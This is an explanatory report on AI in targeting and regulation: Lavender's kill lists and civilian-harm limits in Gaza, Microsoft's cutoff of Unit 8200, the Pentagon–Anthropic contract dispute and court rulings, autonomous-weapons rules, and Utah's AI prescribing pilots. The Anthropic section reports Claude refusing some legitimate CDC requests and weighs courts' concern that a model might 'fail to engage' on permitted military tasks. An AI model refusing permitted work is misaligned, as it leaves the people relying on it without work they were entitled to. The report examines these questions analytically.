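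The officers' accounts differed. B. remembered a limit of 15 that fell to five after the first week and then rose again, while A. remembered 20 for most of his service. E. said the mass bombing of junior members lasted only a week or two. If so, the bombing was nearly over by the time the army adopted Lavender's lists, and the army may have attacked far fewer than the 37,000 people listed. But B. spoke of killing "thousands" through the automated systems.

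### Membership, threshold and bystanders

The account describes three separate decisions, each of which put more people at risk.

| Decision | Before the war | Reported for autumn 2023 | Who was newly at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a target | Senior operatives, a few dozen names | Every member of the military wing; at times police and civil defence workers | Junior members, and civilians who resemble them in the data |
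| Where the threshold sits | Lavender was only an aid to analysts | Lower on days when targets ran short | People with weaker evidence against them |
| How many bystanders may die | Often none, sometimes up to five, rarely ten or more | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior target | Families and neighbours |

Someone who had worked with the data science team told +972 Magazine that the training data counted employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers as members. This made such workers likely to score highly. It also made the software treat their ordinary patterns of communication as signs of membership, so it would flag other civilians with similar patterns.

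Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known members less closely, so the system probably misidentifies them more often than people already on the list. B. said his superiors kept shouting for more targets, and that on days without enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

The limit on bystanders concerns people whom nobody suspected of anything. B. said that attacking became very difficult when the limit fell to five, because officers could not bomb a house while the whole family was in it. If 1,000 junior members were each at home with nine relatives, a limit of five would prevent the army from bombing any of the houses. A limit of 20 would let it bomb all of them, putting 9,000 relatives at risk whether the list was 90% or 100% accurate.

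The limit also applied to an estimate, which could be badly wrong. Kingsley reports that the army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate how many residents had left each one. Officers typically assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood. On 16 November 2023 the air force, which said it was aiming at a tunnel, hit a house on the edge of Gaza City. Sixteen people had lived there before the war. If four-fifths of the neighbourhood had left, the method would have given an estimate of about three people in the house. There were 52, because relatives had moved in, and at least 42 died, according to two brothers who survived.

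### Why 90% does not give a number of deaths

If the sample was random and the reviewers judged it correctly, Lavender's false discovery rate was 10% at the threshold in use that day. At that rate, 3,700 of 37,000 people would be wrongly marked. A sample of 300 would leave a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true number could be between roughly 2,400 and 5,000.

The threshold may also have been different when the staff drew the sample. Suppose they drew it from a list of 15,000 people, 1,500 of them wrongly marked, and officers later lowered the threshold until the list reached 37,000. If 40% of the 22,000 added people were not members, the list would contain 10,300 mistakes, an error rate of 28%, but the army could still truthfully say its check had found 90% accuracy.

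It is also unclear what counted as an error. +972 Magazine describes the check as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", while B. took the other 10% to be people outside the military wing. If reviewers tested only for affiliation, they might have counted police officers or civil defence workers on Hamas's payroll as correctly marked. For example, if they counted 270 people in a sample of 300 as correct, and 45 of those were such workers, only 75% of the sample would have been members of the military wing.

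A check of names would also miss a mistake that B. said was common. The list would correctly name a member of Hamas, but he had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the army would follow the phone to a house and bomb whoever had it.

Finally, people who are marked are not necessarily killed, and most of the civilians killed may never have been marked. Suppose 1,000 strikes each kill the person the army was tracking and three bystanders. With a 10% error rate, 100 of the targets are wrong, but the strikes also kill 3,000 bystanders, who are not counted in the error rate. Some of those 3,000 deaths might be lawful, because the law requires commanders to weigh expected civilian harm against expected military advantage. Killing the wrong targets brought no real advantage to justify the deaths of the 300 bystanders beside them, but commanders are judged on what they could reasonably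 have known at the time.

### The military's reply

The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) gives the military's statement in full. The military called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful, and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm of each strike. It also said that most of its munitions were precision-guided, and that Hamas places its fighters and weapons among civilians. The six officers partly agreed with this description of Hamas, but said that the army had routinely chosen to bomb junior members in homes where no military activity was taking place.

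The military also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture in Tel Aviv by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. According to +972 Magazine, which obtained footage, he described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said his staff rank the results and set a threshold. He did not name Lavender, and he stressed that people make the final decisions.

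Some officers defended using the system. B. trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Another said that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior member, so the army has to live with some mistakes. But a strike on a man asleep at home can often wait while officers check who else is in the building. Kingsley reports that tracing the phones of a building's other known residents was laborious and could take more than an hour. At an hour each, checking 5,000 targets would take 5,000 hours, which a busy army may not have. The army was short of time partly because it chose to pursue so many people at once, and the duty to take feasible precautions applies to every attack.

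### What later reporting and research added

The most important later evidence is Kingsley's investigation for The New York Times, which drew on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It confirmed that the army had raised the limit on how many civilians a strike could put at risk. An order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when the targets were the lowest-ranking fighters. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said they remained lawful.

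The investigation supports parts of both accounts of Lavender. Sixteen soldiers and officials described it as one of the databases that listed suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. That is closer to the military's account than to the account of a machine that scores the whole population. But three officers said that in some units, being listed in Lavender was enough to confirm someone as a militant. Other units required officers to overhear the person talking about a role in Hamas's military wing. The military said that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone. If checks varied between units, that would explain why sincere witnesses disagree.

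In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary with 24 anonymous members of the Israeli military. The title is the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) recounts the film's gravest claim, that the army approved a strike that might kill 500 civilians for one target. The military denies ever approving anything close to that. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that only one interviewee makes this claim and that the filmmakers did not ask the military for comment before releasing the film. The filmmakers say they checked testimony against classified documents.

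In a ten-page response published in October, the military denied ever automatically authorising strikes that endangered a fixed number of civilians, according to Fabian's *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*. It also said that intelligence staff see only the early stages of a strike. A military source quoted in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’* said the later stages are planning, legal review, a commander's approval and possibly a reassessment in real time.

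The two sides may be describing the same numbers. According to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026), the military accepts that commanders used numerical thresholds for civilian harm, but says these only determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that this officer still had to decide whether the harm was excessive. But if officers approved nearly every strike expected to kill fewer than 20 civilians, the threshold worked as an allowance. The military could settle much of this dispute by publishing how many proposed strikes on junior members its officers rejected, and the expected death toll of each.

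Academic work has added legal analysis but little new evidence about the software. Woodcock and Rehak argued in a June 2026 paper that using Lavender systematically violates international law. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) puts the system's error margin at 10%, but that figure comes from an internal check known only through anonymous officers. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the army used in Gaza, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the military's systems.

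Official inquiries have not filled that gap. A UN commission concluded in 2025 that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza. Israel rejects that finding, which concerns the war as a whole. The military says it has reviewed hundreds of incidents. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, according to *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026). The ministry does not separate fighters from civilians, and nobody has established how many of the dead had been marked by Lavender or how many died beside someone it had marked.

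### Who could change the settings

The high command changed the limits on civilian harm by order, sometimes within days. The dates in the table come from Kingsley, except the date of the third change, which comes from +972 Magazine.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2023 | Mid-ranking officers may risk up to 20 civilians per strike |
| 8 October | All strikes together may endanger up to 500 civilians a day; removed two days later |
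| About two weeks into the war | Officers may adopt Lavender's lists without further checks |
| 5 November | Special permission needed to endanger more than 10 civilians when striking low-ranking militants who pose no imminent threat |
| Late January 2024 | Special permission needed for nearly all strikes that endanger more than 10, except those on the most senior commanders |

Even after January, mid-ranking officers could approve most strikes that endangered ten civilians or fewer, which would have been unusual before the war. Some changes came from much lower down. One officer told +972 Magazine that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system "totally of my own accord", because the number of attacks had fallen. In retrospect, he thought this was a serious decision, and said such decisions "were not made at high levels".

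The daily limit was the only one of these rules that capped the total harm. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, told the Times that officers might have taken it as a quota to fill. But without it, the army could approve any number of strikes as long as each one passed individually. Ben Daniel argues that once an army produces targets by the thousand, one can learn almost nothing about the overall result by examining attacks one at a time. This criticism applies to the law as well as to Israel's orders, because the law assesses proportionality separately for each attack.

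Outsiders could see very little of this. The order of 7 October became public more than 14 months later, when the Times reported it. But American special operations officers knew about the method for estimating bystanders, and from November 2023 they repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that it was inaccurate. Some of +972 Magazine's sources said American pressure had helped to end the mass bombing of junior members in their homes. They also cited the destruction of most homes, while E. attributed the end of the bombing mainly to a wish to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon.

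### Microsoft's withdrawal of services

The one documented case of an outside organisation cutting off part of the technology concerned surveillance, not targeting. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit, identified as Unit 8200, was using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to store recordings of phone calls by civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced a review led by the law firm Covington & Burling and noted that its standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

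On 25 September the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had reviewed only its own business records because its privacy commitments barred it from examining a customer's files. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain. A supplier that cannot examine a customer's files depends on leaks to find out whether the customer is breaking its terms.

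Microsoft made the decision seven weeks after the first report, which is fast compared with a court or a legislature. Microsoft employees had been protesting the company's work for Israel, and The New Arab reports that a dozen were fired or arrested. Microsoft kept providing other services, including cybersecurity, and nobody has shown that the disabled services supported Lavender or that the decision led the army to change any targeting rule. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the military responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

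## The Pentagon and Anthropic: who limits military uses of AI

Microsoft cut off services to an Israeli military unit only after a newspaper reported what the unit was doing with them. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, set its limits in advance. Its terms barred the US military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets by itself. The Pentagon wanted both limits removed. When Anthropic refused in February 2026, the government banned its products from defence work. The company sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

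The military already had its own rules on autonomous weapons, but they are mostly internal policy, which the Pentagon can change by itself.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, such as a missile that homes in on a ship the operator chose.

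Both kinds must leave the people who command and operate them "appropriate levels of human judgment" in deciding when to use force. The directive has never clearly defined "appropriate", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out. A fixed rule would be hard to write because weapons differ in their targets and in how quickly they must act. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles aims at objects and has only seconds to react, while a drone looking for people in a town could often wait for a person to decide. But such a flexible standard leaves much of the decision to whoever applies it.

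Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. Some weapons are exempt, including operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against a sudden attack. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for an urgent military need. The directive therefore does not ban fully autonomous weapons, even ones that kill people. It covers only weapons, so software like Lavender, which suggests targets and leaves people to launch the attack, would generally fall outside it.

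Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody agrees on what "autonomous weapons" means. If an operator sends a drone to attack the armoured vehicles in a valley, one can argue either that the operator selected the group or that the drone selected each vehicle. On the first reading, the weapon is semi-autonomous and avoids the senior review.

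In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That deadline had passed by the end of September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

### From approving strikes to monitoring them

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to attack. The Pentagon did not publish it, but Bloomberg News reviewed a copy, and NDTV carried the report. The doctrine describes current systems as having a "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. A new chapter on the future describes systems in which AI initiates actions "with human monitoring", and says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.

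The difference between requiring approval and allowing a veto matters most when there isn't time to examine every target. Suppose a system proposes 100 targets an hour, five of them wrong, and an officer can examine 40, two of them wrong. The officer catches one of the two and rejects no correct targets. If every strike needs approval, the military carries out 39 strikes an hour, one of them on a wrong target. If strikes go ahead unless the officer stops them, it carries out 99, four of them on wrong targets. The change is attractive because the military hits 95 correct targets instead of 38, but it also makes four times as many mistakes.

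The doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output, keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official's statement is compatible with the new chapter, because the chapter describes what the military may do later.

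The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It aims for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November reported in DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

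### The Senate committee's proposal

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would write parts of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but also gives it some content. The systems it covers would have to:

- let human operators supervise them, intervene and stop them;
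- have fail-safes that allow manual control;
- give operators adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target;
- comply with the law of war, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The draft would also make the existing review process a legal requirement and create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The office may struggle because the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

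The committee was willing to allow autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its only categorical ban covers decisions to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic bills.

If a statute required human judgment, a defence secretary could not drop the requirement alone. But a committee draft has no legal force until Congress passes a final text and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. It is unclear what has happened to these provisions since the summer.

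### How the contract broke down

The fullest account of the dispute is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, under a looser usage policy than the commercial one. By January 2026 the policy allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

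At first the Pentagon did not treat these exclusions as a security risk. One of its agencies gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, which made it harder to grant one company an exception.

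Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

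Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to either limit. Allowing exceptions was a concession for Anthropic, but having to phone a supplier for permission would look much more like a veto to a commander in the middle of an operation.

The dispute worsened over a question that an Anthropic executive had asked a software contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Michael took the question as a challenge to a use that the contract clearly allowed. Lin found that the record does not show whether the executive was worried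 about Claude's abilities, the law or something else, and that Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin found these threats hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to it.

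Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed two formal designations under separate statutes. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote that they were "very close".

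### Limits in a contract and limits in a model

Much of the legal argument depends on how Anthropic restricts Claude. Lin describes three layers, which work differently in the commercial and government versions.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Shapes what the model does and what it refuses | Also shapes the model, in a version tailored to national security work |
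| Safeguards during use | Detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see; cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Bars a wide range of uses | Bars fewer uses, but included the two exclusions |

A contract limits what the customer may do but does not change the software. If the Pentagon had broken the policy, Claude Gov might have done the task anyway. Anthropic could then have complained, sued or ended the relationship, but only if it had found out, and it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

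A limit trained into the model applies whenever the model is used, even when no one is monitoring it. But training is imprecise, so a model may refuse a permitted task or carry out a forbidden one. The supplier's lawyers also cannot simply grant an exception to a user who has good reason for one. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the government and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's work.

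The supplier also has little control after delivery. According to the evidence before Lin, a deployed Claude Gov model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before anyone may use it in operations.

Testing reduces the risk of an unexpected refusal but cannot rule it out. If testers give a new model 3,000 realistic military tasks and it refuses none, they can be about 95% confident that it would refuse fewer than one in 1,000 such tasks. If the military then used it 100,000 times, it could still refuse nearly 100 times, and it might refuse more often in situations the testers had not thought of. This is true of any supplier's model. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI.

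### "An adversary" or "any person"

The designations rested on two laws with similar wording. Section 3252 of the military code dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about attacks on defence systems through their suppliers. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) applies to agencies across the government, and challenges to its use go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

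| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
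| Result | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not covert. She found no reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. It had not explained why milder measures would not work, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, although the regulations require it to come from the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

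A month later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the other designation was lawful. He reasoned that training Claude to refuse certain tasks manipulates how it functions. The majority did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but thought that the application of this statute depends on what a supplier does to a product, regardless of its motive. They accepted that section 3252 required a bad motive and that Lin had reasonably found none, so the two results were consistent.

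The majority linked Claude's training to a contract dispute about weapons and surveillance. According to MeriTalk, it reasoned that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contractual restrictions through training, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". It cited refusals that government users had already met and the dispute over the overseas operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment. The court thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

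This is the weakest part of the majority's reasoning on the facts. The CDC's refusals came from the commercial model, and Lin found that, outside the contract negotiations, Anthropic's government customers had only praised Claude's performance. But Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court asked only whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable, not whether Claude would fail, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

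Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the National Law Review, she argued that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts and should take its meaning from them. On her reading, the statute covers deceptive or subversive manipulation, which does not include a company openly building safety limits into its product. She warned that any contractor who enforces a term the government dislikes could now have to give way or be treated as a national security threat.

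Both sides can find support in the statute's wording. Congress put "maliciously" next to only one verb, which suggests that the others do not all require malice. But if every deliberate design choice counts as manipulation, the list hardly needs "sabotage", and the definition covers most of the software industry. The law firm writing in the National Law Review gives the example of a company that can cut off online software when a customer does not pay. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind.

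### Where the courts do disagree

Motive mattered in only one case because the two statutes are worded differently. That difference does not explain the constitutional rulings, since both courts applied the First Amendment's protection of free speech to much the same events.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth attacked its rhetoric and ideology in his announcement. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. The Pentagon had kept negotiating after Anthropic made its views public. The D.C. Circuit majority took this as a sign that the Pentagon did not mind the criticism, but Lin thought it showed that the government wanted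 a public punishment and was prepared to make a deal quietly afterwards.

The courts may have differed partly because Lin was also reviewing Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's boycott, which a disagreement over a Pentagon contract can't easily justify. They also disagreed about procedure. Lin held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond beforehand, while the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon needed to act quickly and could hear the company afterwards.

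The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider bans. Contractors may not use Claude to perform a Pentagon contract, but it is not always clear which uses that includes. The National Law Review asks whether it covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude and supports the staff working on the contract. It expects some contractors to remove Anthropic's products altogether.

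Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s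 Case Next?*, 2026).

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected leaders and their appointees, unlike a software company, answer to the public for how the country fights. If every supplier could exclude the lawful uses it disapproved of, military policy would depend on whose product a unit was using. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it takes the work and keeps control over lawful uses. A soldier who relies on a system that unexpectedly refuses a task may die, whatever the supplier's motive.

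Anthropic's best argument is that its product may not be good enough for a use even when that use is legal. A manufacturer that knows how its model fails may know more about this than the customer, and it has no obligation to sell the model for a purpose it considers unsafe. The government answers that the law already sets the limits, but this argument is weaker for autonomous weapons and surveillance than for most uses. No US statute bans autonomous weapons outright, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. Amodei argued that surveillance law did not anticipate software that can combine vast amounts of scattered information about a person.

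Neither argument settles what should happen when the two sides cannot agree. The Pentagon could have bought from another company, as Amodei suggested and as Lin's ruling still allows. That would have kept a private company from controlling military policy without branding the company a threat. The Pentagon objected that Claude could still reach it through subcontractors even if it cancelled its own agreement. The D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's wish to cut ties completely rather than slowly review every system that used Claude. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors, and found no sign that the Pentagon had considered those rules.

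Even if Anthropic wins the rehearing, a supplier's refusal is a limited form of oversight. Hegseth told the company in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. An exclusion in one company's contract lasts only as long as the government needs that company. The exclusion may still delay a use or draw public attention to it. Several of the bills on military AI reached Congress in the months after the dispute, though not necessarily because of it.

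### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the day after Hegseth's announcement, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the data company Palantir, helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

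The cause is not publicly established. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). The Pentagon opened an investigation but had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

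All these statements could be true at once. Suppose, for illustration, that an old database listed the school as part of the base. Maven could have passed on the entry and a language model could have summarised it, both correctly, before an officer checked the same database and approved the strike. The mistake would then have come from the data and the lack of an independent check. AI might have contributed only by leaving people less time to notice the error. If the software had instead omitted a warning or ranked the building highly on weak evidence, it would have been a more direct cause.

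To tell these possibilities apart, investigators need to know what data went into the system, what the system produced, what the officer saw and how long the officer had to decide. Anthropic could not supply this information, because it cannot see the military's prompts. The Senate committee's record-keeping rule would preserve some of this information for the systems it covers.

NDTV reports that several targeting experts hope more automation could prevent such errors. For example, software could compare each target with public maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. That would help only if the maps were up to date and someone had time to act on the flags.

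If an officer approved the strike, neither of Anthropic's exclusions would have prevented it, because the weapon would not have been fully autonomous and the target was not under domestic surveillance. The contract dispute hardly addressed whether the review was good enough.

### Talks at the United Nations

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Campaigners want a rule requiring "meaningful human control", a stronger safeguard than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels" of human judgment.

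On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

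If the experts adopt the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, the rules will probably not cover systems in which software proposes a target and a person approves it, even if the person takes only a few seconds.

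## Utah's prescribing pilots: loosening oversight in stages

Utah officials planned from the start to revise the limits on two AI systems that prescribe medicine. Doctronic, a health technology company, has renewed prescriptions since January 2026. Nolla Health, a start-up, has issued new prescriptions for acne since 5 October. At first, physicians check every prescription before it goes out. If the system does well enough, they check prescriptions afterwards, and later only a sample of them. Both pilots are tests before full use, like Amsterdam's welfare pilot.

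### Setting a rule aside for one company

Normally only licensed clinicians may prescribe. In 2024 Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it sign "regulatory mitigation agreements", in which the state promises not to enforce particular rules against one company while keeping them in force for everyone else. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the field, which for medicine is the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign.

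The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since May, limits a first agreement to 12 months and allows up to two 12-month extensions, so the state must eventually change the rule or let the exemption lapse. An agreement must set out the limits on use, the safeguards, what the company must tell patients and what it must report. The office must audit the system regularly and can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

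### What each company may do

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's terms. Although the title calls it a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the details with prescription records held by the Surescripts network. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent tests, and decides whether clinical guidelines support a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

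Nolla's users answer a medical questionnaire and photograph their face from five angles. The software scores the acne and chooses a treatment. The table gives the main terms for both companies. Nolla's terms come from the office's answers, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) and a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

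| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Utah residents with a verified existing prescription | Adults in Utah with mild to moderate acne |
| Permitted drugs | 191 at first, including blood thinners, antidepressants and contraceptives; two since removed | Eight drugs applied to the skin |
| Excluded | Controlled substances, new prescriptions, changes of dose | Controlled substances, pills, hormonal treatments, isotretinoin |
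| When a physician takes over | Complex cases, conflicting information, or a request from the patient or pharmacist | Severe acne, pregnancy, breastfeeding or other risk factors (the software may simply refuse); a patient's request |
| Liability | Patients can still sue; the company must insure itself or carry malpractice cover | The same |
| Reports | Monthly, with approvals, refusals and agreement with physicians; also complaints and known harm | Monthly and quarterly; severe harm within 24 hours, after which physicians again check everything in advance |
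| Who can end the pilot | The office or the company, at any time and for any reason | The office, at any time and for any reason |

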